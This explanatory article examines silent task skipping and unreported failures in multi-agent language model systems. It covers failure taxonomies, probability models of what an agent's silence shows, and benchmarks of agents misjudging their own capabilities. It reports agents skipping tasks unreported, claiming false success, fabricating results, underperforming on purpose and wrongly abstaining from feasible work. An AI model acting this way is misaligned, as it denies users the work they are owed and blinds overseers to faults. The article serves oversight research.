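# Silent task skipping and unreported failures in multi-agent language model systems

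## What a silent skip is and how failures are normally reported

A silent skip occurs when an AI agent leaves an assigned task, or one step of it, undone and nobody receives a report that it is missing. An agent here means a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a file system, a browser or a company database. Organisations have begun to run several agents together, and a silent skip can then also hide how many agents a fault has affected. If one fault affects several agents and only one of them reports it, people repair that agent and assume the others are working properly. Researchers have studied parts of this problem, but hardly ever the whole of it.

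### From assignment to summary

In a common arrangement, an orchestrator (an agent or an ordinary program) splits a job into tasks, hands them to worker agents and collects the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a hub with spokes and points out that the workers generally cannot see the full task.

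Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working multi-agent system. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the agent's working text once it grows past 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then creates subagents and gives each a search task. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again, and returns condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it needs another round. When it has enough, it passes everything to another agent that adds citations, and the user gets an answer based on material that has been condensed at least twice.

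Humans can learn of a failure in a multi-agent system in only a few ways. A tool can return an error or time out, and the surrounding software can raise an alarm. The agent can escalate the problem by reporting it to a human or to an agent with more authority. If neither happens, someone can still read the output and notice that something is missing.

Much of this reporting relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that each own a task and report status, while people set the goals and review the output. A status report can be just a label the agent changes itself. In a developer's walkthrough on alexop.dev, the agent that claimed a task from the shared list also changes its status to "completed".

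About 75% of failures in *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, triggered no explicit error. The system returned a plausible but unusable answer, and only human inspection revealed the fault. This figure includes every kind of bad answer, so it doesn't show how many were skipped tasks. "Silent failure" usually has this broad sense. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses it for runs that finish without an error message or timeout but with slightly worse output. Human readers seem to matter in practice too, since Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, credits them with catching roughly 70% of the silent failures in one deployed assistant.

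### Five places where a task can vanish

Suppose a company tells an orchestrator to close the books for March, which includes sending a customer an invoice.

A task may be skipped because the orchestrator never assigns it. Anthropic found that without detailed task descriptions, its agents duplicated work and left gaps. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-industry chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Strictly speaking, a skip in such a case is the orchestrator's error, since the human gave it the whole job. The subagents can't easily catch the mistake because none of them has the full list of tasks.

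A worker may also receive the task and judge it impossible. Its instructions may wrongly omit the mail tool, or the tool's description may be so poor that the agent mistakes it for something else. If the agent does have the tool, permission or skill, its conclusion is a false incapacity belief. (Reid and colleagues use "planning" for output that would count as planning if a human had produced it, without any claim about what goes on inside the model, and "belief" can be read the same way.) A skip at this point leaves very little evidence. The agent made no tool call, so no tool returned an error, and the trace (the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) may contain one sentence of reasoning or nothing.

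The third possibility is that the agent tries to do the task but something blocks it, such as an expired password. In this case, the trace does contain an error. The agent may retry, find another route, or go on to the next task. Anthropic reports that telling an agent that a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well", but the agent can also adapt by leaving the step out.

A worker can also record the failure in its working notes but omit it from the result it returns. Subagents are supposed to condense their work for the orchestrator, so a line about one unsent invoice may be cut to make room for the results the orchestrator requested. If the requested output format has no field for undone work, the worker is very likely to leave the failure out.

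Finally, the orchestrator can receive the report and leave it out of the summary that the human reads. More layers create more chances for this omission. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a parent orchestrator that communicates with only two "feature leads", each of which divides its brief among its own specialists. The parent never receives those details, which keeps its context short but puts an extra summary between the failure and the human.

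Anyone who investigates afterwards needs to know where along this path the task disappeared, but from outside all five cases look the same because the customer has no invoice. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its research system when users complained that agents were missing obvious information. Its engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing.

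### Silent skips and their relatives

Several other failures end with the work undone or badly done. Most of them can be told apart by whether the agent did the work and what it reported.

| | Did the agent do the work? | What did it report? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent skip | No | Nothing about the missing task | "I updated the ledger and filed the receipts." |
| Abstention | No | That it will not or cannot do the task | "I have no way to send invoices." |
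| False success | No, or only in part | That the task is complete | "I sent the invoice." |
| Fabrication | No | An invented value or result | "The delivery receipt is no. 88213", when no receipt exists |
| Deliberate underperformance | Worse than it could have, or not at all | Usually nothing about holding back | Could look like any of the rows above |

These categories overlap. An agent that skips the invoice and then reports "everything is done" has moved from a silent skip to a false success, and it may not have checked anything before making that claim. Fabrication often comes with a claim of success as well.

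An abstention is a false abstention if the task was feasible. An agent that wrongly believes it lacks a tool can produce either a false abstention or a silent skip, depending only on whether it reports that belief. The false abstention is much easier for the operator to correct, because someone can read "I have no way to send invoices", recognize the mistake, and fix it quickly.

Deliberate underperformance is hard to place in the table because it is defined by motive, and neither question reveals a motive. A silent skip can happen without any intent to deceive, for example because of a wrong line in a settings file or an instruction that dropped out of a long working text. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues similarly attributed most organisational risk to models that are not capable enough, and much less to strategic deception, though they also told practitioners to follow the research on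 deception as models improve. An investigator who finds a skip should probably look for an ordinary fault first, without assuming that it was the cause.

### An invented example with three agents

In a hypothetical case, a company runs three agents, one for each sales region. Each starts from its own copy of the same settings file, which includes the false statement that agents cannot send invoices. The invoicing tool actually works for all three.

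Agent A reads the line and reports to a human that it has invoices to send and apparently no way to send them. The human finds the mistake and corrects A's copy of the file. Agent B reads the same line, takes it as true and skips its invoices without telling anyone. Agent C also reads the line but calls the tool anyway, and its invoices go out. The company's dashboard shows only the problem that A reported, marked as solved.

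The wrong line is a shared defect, meaning one fault that affects several agents at once. The repair removed it from one copy but left it in the other two and in the original file, which the company will use to start its next agent. A looks like the least reliable of the three because it is the only one with a recorded fault. B and C both have clean records, although B's customers are getting no invoices. Anyone who compared C's success with the settings file would find the error, but C reported nothing unusual, so nobody has a reason to compare them. How much B's clean record should reassure the company depends on how likely an agent with this fault is to report it.

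Agents can share a defect through similar underlying models as well as through a settings file. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. For example, three agents with separate, correct settings could still all misread the same tool description.

### MAST, the usual classification

People who classify such failures usually start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Later work such as *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) adopts its categories unchanged.

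Six human experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, each spending more than 20 hours, and derived the failure categories from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the traces independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). OpenAI's language model o1 then applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a check, it found 77% of the failures that humans had marked.

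MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design issues include disobeying the task and repeating steps, and make up about 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%, and poor verification of the work for the remaining 24% or so. (The shares of the modes add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all labelled failures and not of all traces.) No mode is called skipping, but six come near it:

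| MAST mode | Share | How it comes near a silent skip |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | The agent reasons that it should do a step and then does something else |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The agent leaves out something the task required |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody checks, so the gap goes through |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The agent proceeds on a wrong assumption, which could be about its own tools |
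| Premature termination | 6.2% | The run ends with objectives unmet |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | The agent has information that others need and does not pass it on |

Each of these also covers much besides skipping, so their shares can't be added together to get a rate for skips. The percentages are also more dated than the definitions, because they come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in systems that failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time.

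Information withholding is the closest match for a failure that an agent knows about but does not report. Cemri and colleagues give the example of an agent in charge of a phone service that does not tell its supervisor agent what format the username must have. The supervisor does not ask, and repeatedly tries and fails to log in. The researchers warn that such missing information can look the same from outside whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost part of the conversation.

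The small share for withholding may mean that it seldom happens, or that annotators seldom see it, since they can apply the label only where the trace shows that the agent had the information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy built on 3,211 failed traces, has a similar pattern. A sample of 50 traces was enough to find every broad category, but finding some rare labels, including poor information sharing, took far larger samples.

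A bigger limitation for the present subject is MAST's unit of analysis. Each record in *MAD*, the published dataset, contains one system's trace on one benchmark task, with a yes or no for each of the 14 modes. Because the benchmark supplies the task, somebody always knows it exists and can check whether the system did it, but nobody at the company is looking for B's invoices. A label on a single trace also doesn't show whether another agent had the same fault and reported it. And as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas A, B and C each work from a separate copy and never see one another's results. MAST can help an investigator name what went wrong inside B's run, but only after somebody decides to examine that run.

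## What an agent's silence can and cannot show

How much an operator can conclude from a clean record like agent B's depends on the reporting probability, the chance that an agent with a fault reports it within a stated period.

### One silent agent

As an illustration, suppose that 20 of 100 agents have a fault, that each faulty agent has a 90% chance of reporting its fault within a week, and that working agents never raise false alarms. By the end of the week, about 18 faulty agents have reported, leaving about 82 silent agents, 2 of them faulty. A silent agent then has roughly a 2% chance of being faulty. If the chance of reporting is only 10%, about 98 agents stay silent and 18 of them are faulty, so a silent agent's chance of being faulty is about 18%. If faulty agents never report, all 100 stay silent and that chance is 20%, the same as before the week began.

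In general, let $p$ be the prior probability of a fault (the probability before anyone looks at the reports) and $r$ the reporting probability. Then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

The numerator is the chance that an agent is both faulty and silent, and the denominator is the chance that it is silent for any reason. With $p = 0.2$, the result is about 0.02 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.18 at $r = 0.1$. At $r = 0$ the agent never reports, so its silence leaves the probability of a fault unchanged at 0.2.

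Epidemiologists face the same problem when a country stops finding cases of a disease. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a retrospective study of the end of wild polio in Nigeria, applies this formula month by month. Surveillance sensitivity replaces $r$, and each month without a positive test raises the probability that the virus is gone.

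The formula above leaves out false alarms. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, on animal disease, includes them. If a working agent raises a false alarm with probability $f$, the result becomes

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a silent agent's chance of being faulty is 0.027, compared with 0.024 without false alarms, so a modest rate of false alarms hardly changes what an operator can infer from silence. It makes reports much less reliable, since only about 69% of the agents that report a fault would actually have one. If $f$ equals $r$, the agent reports a fault as often when it works as when it doesn't, and the operator learns nothing from its reports or its silence.

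### What goes into the reporting probability

A report reaches a human only if several things happen in a row. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* breaks the detection of foot-and-mouth disease in North African cattle into such a chain. At a workshop, vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia gave their general impressions of how likely each step was. They put the chance that an infected animal shows visible signs at 95%, that the farmer or herder sees the animal at 95%, that somebody then calls a vet at 70%, and that the vet suspects the disease and sends a sample at 100%. Multiplied together, these give about a 63% chance that a sample is sent for testing, and most of the loss comes from cases where nobody calls a vet.

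When an agent works in a team, reporting a fault might take four steps. The agent must get a task that runs into the fault, treat it as a fault, and include it in the result it returns. The orchestrator must then pass it on. If these steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the probability that the fault is reported is about 0.4.

A false incapacity belief breaks this chain at the second link. An agent whose settings wrongly list sending invoices as beyond its abilities treats this as an ordinary limit, not a fault to report. If the second figure falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the whole product falls to 0.05, and a silent agent's chance of being faulty is 0.19, against 0.2 to begin with. An expired password at least produces an error message, which looks like a fault. The value of $r$ therefore depends on both the agent and the type of fault. An agent that reliably reports expired passwords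 may still report almost none of its false limits.

The first link is easy to forget. B's silence means nothing in a week when B had no invoices to send.

Diagnostic tools can also fail silently. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a backup failed for 60 days. During the search for the cause, the operating system silently denied access to several diagnostic tools. They returned empty output, which the investigation recorded as "normal/empty". Wu's remedy was to make each tool record when it was denied access, so that a denial could be distinguished from a search that found nothing.

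An operator can't work out $r$ from the reports alone, because they leave out the faults that nobody reported. Wu acknowledges that his collection of incidents has this gap. It contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it may not include the longest silences. To estimate $r$, the operator needs another way to find out which agents are faulty, such as introducing faults on purpose.

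### Does a longer silence help?

A longer silence would be more reassuring if a faulty agent had an independent chance $r$ of reporting its fault each week. The probability of it staying silent for $n$ weeks would then be $(1-r)^n$. Even with $r = 0.1$, twenty silent weeks would lower the chance of a fault from 0.2 to about 0.03.

But an agent that starts every week from the same model and the same settings file will probably read the wrong line the same way every week. In the extreme case, where later weeks repeat the first, the chance of a fault after twenty silent weeks is 0.18, the same as after one. The most serious weakness of the simple formula is probably that it doesn't account for this dependence between weeks, so it can overstate the evidence from a long clean record, which may be no stronger than the evidence from a single week.

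A less extreme assumption is that some agents never report and the others do so sooner or later. Let $q$ be the share that never report, and suppose that having a fault makes an agent neither more nor less likely to belong to that group. However long the silence lasts, the chance of a fault cannot fall below

$$\frac{pq}{1-p+pq}$$

because $pq$ is the share of agents that are faulty and will never report it, while the $1-p$ working agents are silent too. For $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$ this floor is about 0.07. The table uses those values, with a reporting probability of 0.5 per week for the agents that do report.

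| Silent weeks | Chance of a fault if every agent can report | Chance of a fault if 30% never report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |

After three weeks, the operator could wait another year and learn almost nothing more. The operator couldn't learn $q$ from the silence either, because working agents are silent whichever group they belong to. The same formula applies to an operator who has one agent and doesn't know whether it reports faults. An operator who thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent never reports them should expect the same floor.

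New faults set another limit. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on polio in Australia, certainty builds up over successive periods without a case only until the risk of a new importation cancels what each further period adds. For agents, let $i$ be the chance that a working agent acquires a fault in a given week, for example because somebody edits its settings. If $i$ is smaller than $r$ and both stay constant, the chance of a fault at the end of each silent week settles at

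$$\frac{i(1-r)}{r(1-i)}$$

With $i = 0.01$, this is about 0.001 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.09 at $r = 0.1$. (The Nigerian study assumed a risk of reintroduction centred on 1 in 1,000, since nearly every other country had already eliminated the virus. Companies that change their agents' prompts every few days are probably not so lucky.)

### When another agent has reported

Suppose agent A reports a fault and a human confirms it, while agent B has reported nothing. How likely is it that B also has a fault?

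Reliability engineers have a simple model for this that splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause that affects the whole group. The "beta factor" is the fraction with a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and describes it as still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508. This section uses a pairwise version, $b$, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that also hit one particular other component.

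With probability $b$, A's fault is shared, and then B has it too. Otherwise A's fault tells us nothing about B, whose chance of a fault is still about $p$. So

$$P(\text{B faulty} \mid \text{A faulty}) \approx b + (1-b)p$$

which is 0.68 for $b = 0.6$ and $p = 0.2$. (A stricter calculation leaves shared faults out of B's remaining chance and gives 0.63.) The US nuclear regulator uses an expression of the same form in NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) for the chance that both of two backup components fail, given that one has failed because of a specific lapse.

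To take account of B's silence, put this new probability in place of $p$ in the first formula.

| Share of faults that are shared ($b$) | B's chance of a fault after A's report | If B stays silent and $r = 0.9$ | If B stays silent and $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The operator should therefore be much more worried about B after A's report. B's silence removes most of that worry if B usually reports its faults, except where nearly all faults are shared, and almost none if B seldom reports them. In either case, a dashboard that shows A as red and B as green gives the wrong impression of B.

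These figures hold only if A's report is confirmed. With the false alarms described earlier ($f = 0.1$, $r = 0.9$), B's chance of a fault after an unconfirmed report from A is about 0.5 instead of 0.68.

If A and B are near copies and A reported the fault, $r$ is probably not close to 0 for B either, so the table may be too pessimistic. But A's report shows only that such agents can report this fault. Language models often respond differently to the same situation from one run to the next, and A's task may have made the problem more obvious.

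The value of $b$ depends on what the agents have in common. If three agents use copies of one settings file, $b$ is close to 1 for any fault that was in the file before it was copied. Agents in separate departments, with separate prompts, share fewer faults, though agents that run on the same model are still exposed to the monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe. The NRC has failure records to work from. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at US nuclear plants between 1989 and 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units, so the NRC instructs analysts in its handbook to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1 for failures across units. To estimate $b$ for agents, an operator would need a comparable record that traces each fault to every agent it affected.

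According to the same handbook, the beta-factor model covers only the failure of one component alone or of the entire group, so it cannot represent a fault that affects components A and B but not C. The NRC's models use a more detailed method with a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together, but the beta-factor model is enough for a pair of agents.

### Does testing the silent agent settle it?

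When one emergency generator fails at a nuclear plant, the operators test the others. If those start, the operators argue that the failure was a one-off, as they have for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept the successful tests as grounds for ruling out a common cause.

In one example, a generator failed to start because paint had stuck parts of its fuel system together. The NRC attributed the failure to the plant not checking that the generator still worked after maintenance, as plant procedures required. The same lapse could have disabled the other generator after any other job, so the fact that nobody had recently painted that generator did not show it was fine. A routine test found the problem when it did only by luck.

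Part of the NRC's reasoning doesn't apply to agents. The NRC grades how serious a lapse was, and if it gave full credit for everything that happened to work, it would rate every event short of reactor core damage as zero risk. But a company that wants to know whether B can send invoices today should count a successful test invoice as evidence.

The warning about defining the fault too narrowly does carry over. The NRC describes two valves maintained under the same poor procedures. One fails because of a wrong switch setting, and the other could fail because of badly fitted packing, so checking the second valve's switch would miss the problem. If whoever wrote B's settings file was wrong about invoices, the file may also be wrong about refunds, and a test invoice would not reveal the refund error.

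### Gray failure

Cloud engineers have known for some time that a system can look healthy to its monitors while it fails its users. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines this problem based on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its model has a system, an "app" (a program or person that uses the system), an observer inside the system that monitors its health, and a reactor that makes repairs when the observer finds a problem. Gray failure occurs when at least one app observes that the system is unhealthy while the observer classifies it as healthy. The reactor then makes no repair, and the app's problem continues.

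For example, a server can keep sending "heartbeats", regular signals that it is alive, while its request handling is stuck. In one Azure incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost most of their network connection after a move to different hardware. The monitor received their heartbeats through a local channel that didn't use the network, so it kept recording the machines as healthy. The only interruptions in its record came when users rebooted their machines to try to fix the problem.

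An agent's status report is a heartbeat of this kind. It shows that the agent is running and can produce a report. The agent produces it without using the invoicing tool, so the report can't show whether the agent uses that tool at other times.

The definition doesn't quite cover silent skips, though, because it requires someone on the receiving end to notice a problem. A customer who gets no invoice may be perfectly content, and the dashboard shows nothing wrong. Until the company notices that the money is missing, Huang and colleagues would count the skip as either no failure or a latent one. They describe faults that typically begin as latent, then become visible to users, and finally become bad enough for the monitors to detect. A skipped task may stay latent for a very long time because nothing slows down or crashes, which makes it harder to detect than the failures the definition was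 based on.

Huang and colleagues also found that adding spare parts can make a system less reliable. A network sends traffic around a switch that has stopped, but not around one that silently drops some of its data. If a request has to reach many servers, it will probably pass through every core switch, including the bad one. With 4 switches and 20 servers, a given switch handles part of the request with probability $1-(3/4)^{20}$, or more than 99%. Similarly, an orchestrator that spreads one job across many agents can replace an agent that crashes. But if an agent skips its part without reporting it, the job is left incomplete, and this becomes more likely as more agents are added.

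### How an escalation can hide a shared defect

A's report ought to raise suspicion of B, but there are at least five ways it could lower that suspicion instead. These are hypotheses about agents, although the cloud incidents and some of Wu's records offer parallels for several.

1. The repair reaches only the agent that reported, as in the invoice example. In Wu's system, somebody fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others, because the lesson existed only as a change to one file.

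2. The reporter looks like the faulty part. Huang and colleagues describe storage or network faults that crashed virtual machines, after which the monitor blamed the machines, and teams blamed one another. If a company concludes that A is an unreliable agent, it may give A's work to B, which has the same fault and won't mention it. The number of unsent invoices then goes up while the number of reported problems goes down.

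3. The ticket absorbs later reports. Support staff often merge tickets that look like duplicates. If a third agent reports the same fault a week later, its report may end up attached to a ticket that somebody has already marked as solved, and a count of open problems would still show zero.

4. Another agent does the missing work. C may notice the unsent invoices and send them, which is good for the customers and removes the one visible sign that B is skipping them. Huang and colleagues warn about this kind of masking in cloud systems: nobody replaces the failed parts, so they accumulate until there are more of them than the system can tolerate.

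5. Other agents see the report and add nothing. An agent that can read A's ticket may treat the problem as already reported, as people often do. Agents might also do the reverse and repeat A's complaint without having the fault, since Reid and colleagues list a "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors, among the main risks of multi-agent systems. Experiments on groups of agents can test which of these happens.

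The fifth complicates the calculations above, because B may become less likely to report a fault once A has reported one. Silence after a first report can therefore be much weaker evidence that an agent has no fault than silence before it. If B's reporting probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, its silence leaves its chance of a fault at 0.66, but an operator who still assumes 0.9 will put that chance at 0.18.

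None of this is inevitable, and one report can also expose a fault everywhere. That is easiest when the agents read a single settings file instead of separate copies, because then correcting A's problem corrects B's as well, even if nobody has thought about B. With separate copies, it depends on whether the person who makes the repair asks where else the fault could be. At one nuclear plant, a cracked coupling in one emergency generator led inspectors to look at the others. They found similar cracks, and the plant declared a second generator inoperable too. (Its staff had seen similar cracking 20 years earlier and had not written a report.)

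Wu's records suggest that intending to look for the same fault elsewhere isn't enough. The failures that recurred were those the operator had fixed with a single repair. Wu found no recurrences by the end of the study where the operator had added an automatic check of every script, though the study covered only one system for eight weeks. The equivalent for agents would be an automatic check that compares every agent's settings with the tools it actually has, whether or not the agent has reported a problem.

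Combining reports from different places can also reveal a shared cause. Microsoft's engineers collected disk failures from many virtual machines and mapped them onto the layout of the data centre, which led them to overloaded storage and to network switches that had rebooted unexpectedly. Data from any single machine would not have been enough to identify either cause. This method works only if several machines register the failure. If A is the only agent that reports, the operator has nothing to map and must inspect B directly.

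## Experiments on whether agents know what they can do

Agent B in the invoice example skipped its work because a line in a settings file was wrong. Even without such an error, an agent can conclude that it can't do a task, and it can keep believing this long after the cause has gone. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but most of their experiments test for the opposite mistake, in which an agent carries on with a task it can't do.

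### How a false incapacity belief can form

Systems with hundreds of tools often show the agent only a few and let it search a catalogue for the others. An agent that doesn't search can't tell a tool it could have loaded from one that doesn't exist. No published experiment seems to isolate the mistake of treating a loadable tool as nonexistent. Most tests give the agent a fixed list of tools, so any tool missing from the list is unavailable.

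An agent can also treat one error as permanent. If the invoicing server refuses a request because a login has just expired, the agent could log in again, or it could conclude that it has no permission to send invoices. Direct evidence on permission errors is scarce, but *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with a "not found" error. The agent had to find an event record that could be in any of three connected systems. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each guessed one system, got the error and stopped, while Claude Opus 4.7 checked all three. The wording of the error may matter a good deal, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites an experiment in which the wording of tools' error messages determined whether agents recovered.

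Sometimes the agent itself causes the error. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, the agent had to verify a traveller's reservation before completing a cancellation. The user supplied a booking reference, but the verification tool needed an internal ID that the agent had to look up first. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 passed the booking reference to the tool, got an error that the traveller could not be found, and gave up. Ten other models got it right. Someone who read only the error message would probably suspect the tool or the customer's data, not the agent's missing lookup. Stronger models skip such steps too. In an image classification task, five of eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, used a human-readable name where the next tool needed an ID that an earlier tool would have generated.

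An agent may also read a description of its job as a limit on what it is allowed to do. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found a similar effect with tools. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and put them to six models, first with no tools and then with a related tool that the question didn't need. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without tools, it could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

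Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B barely changed, so the effect is far from universal. For Llama 3.3 70B, much of the loss probably came from needless tool calls, which it made in 76% of trials. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%. The experiment used single questions rather than long tasks, and a model that replies that it can only provide weather information has at least disclosed the limit it believes it has, so the results are relevant to models' false beliefs about their abilities but not to silent task skipping.

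### Why the belief can last

An agent that wrongly believes it can't send invoices will not try, so it never sees a successful call that would correct the belief. If it saves the belief to a memory file, later sessions treat it as fact, and other agents that read the file may do the same. No one appears to have measured how long such notes remain in memory or how often agents retest them.

Suppose an agent uses a working tool once a day, the tool returns a random error 5% of the time, and the agent gives up on the tool for good after the first error. There is a 79% chance that it gives up within 30 days. If the agent always retries once before giving up, and the two errors are independent, the chance falls to about 7%.

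An agent can also repeat a mistake without remembering earlier sessions, because a fresh session of the same model often goes wrong in the same place. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on the same 258 feasible tasks. It failed 22 of them all three times and another 25 once or twice. If every task were equally hard and every run independent, its overall failure rate of about 13% would predict fewer than one task failing all three times. Some of the 22 tasks are doubtless just difficult, so this isn't a count of false beliefs. But the result supports the suspicion that many silent weeks from one agent may provide little more evidence than one.

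Even a successful tool call doesn't reliably help. When Paturi and colleagues let each model use the tool properly just before the easy question, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but got 232 others wrong that they had previously got right.

### FeasiGen: removing a tool that the task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built FeasiGen, a method for turning ordinary tasks into impossible ones. It starts with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt every task, and FeasiGen keeps those that all three complete. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the sets of tools that the three models used, the critical tools are

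$$C = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3$$

For example, if one model books a flight with search, calendar and payment tools, and the others use only search and payment, then only search and payment are critical. FeasiGen removed the critical tools from the list, producing 1,036 tasks that an agent should recognize as impossible.

Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks that FeasiGen had labeled infeasible and confirmed the label for 94.7%. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, the model still had a substitute for the missing tool, such as a wiki and a search engine after FeasiGen had removed the dictionary. If a model gives up on one of these 8 tasks, FeasiGen wrongly scores it as correct.

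The prompt tells the model to judge feasibility before doing anything and, if a tool is missing, to reply only with the word STOP and a short note of what is missing. The main measure is the false continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which the model continues anyway. Of the nine models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate at 23.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 24.3%, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest at 73.9%. On τ-bench, a set of multi-step customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time. Continuing to failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

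Some of these continuations may have been harmless. Cheng and colleagues report that models often answered correctly without the tool, perhaps because they had memorized the benchmark. But their counts of correct answers (223 of 1,036 tasks for GPT-5.5) are the same as their counts of false continues, so it's hard to know how many answers were correct.

A bigger problem here is that the method needs a closed list of tools, as the researchers acknowledge. In a system with a searchable catalogue, the agent may be able to find the missing tool by searching, and the STOP that earns a point in FeasiGen would then be a mistake. Training agents to do well on tests like this could therefore make them give up too early in such systems.

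### The planner result

Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in which a planner works out what the task requires and an executor then calls the tools. They report that this reduced the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. In their tables, however, 54.6% is the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, and 17.5% is the rate for one pair, with GPT-5.5 as planner and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as executor. The average is about 49% across all nine single models and about 12% across all eight pairs, so the pairs still did better, although the two groups contain different models.

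It is more informative to compare each planner with the same model working alone.

| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

The two models that did much worse alone made the best planners. The researchers suggest that planning exposes a missing tool before the agent starts work. This may well be right, but a planner that had become quicker to call any task impossible would produce the same figures. A planner that always stopped would score 0%, the best possible result.

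The study can't distinguish these explanations because it ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. Its appendix gives each pair a combined score for possible and impossible tasks, but the score for the possible ones comes from the executor working alone, so a planner that rejected every task wouldn't lower it. For single agents, the combined score doesn't separate wrongly rejected tasks from other failures. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the original tasks on average, and any share of the rest could have been wrongly rejected.

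This gap matters in a real multi-agent system because a planner that wrongly drops the invoices from the plan leaves no error in the trace.

### AgentAbstain: the same task with and without a reason to stop

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, AgentAbstain, can detect an agent that stops too often. It has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair contains a reason not to act, such as a missing tool, a contradictory instruction or conflicting records. To get the pair right, an agent must complete the ordinary task and openly decline or ask a question on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. For tasks that require an action, a program checks the tool calls and GPT-5.4 judges the final reply. For tasks that only ask for information, GPT-5.4 alone decides.

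None of the 17 models got more than 59.5% of pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly tied for first, and GPT-4o came last with 33%. The models again erred mostly by continuing when they should have stopped. On average, they completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and correctly abstained on 59.1% of the others. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result in 74% of the failures.

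The ordinary tasks are more relevant to silent skips. Liu and colleagues report how often three models abstained on tasks they should have completed, both with the usual instructions and with two versions that add caution. The mild version adds one sentence allowing the agent to ask or decline if it can't complete the request. The strict version tells the agent to check the request, the tools and the results, and to refuse if any check fails.

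| Model | Usual instructions | Mild caution | Strict caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
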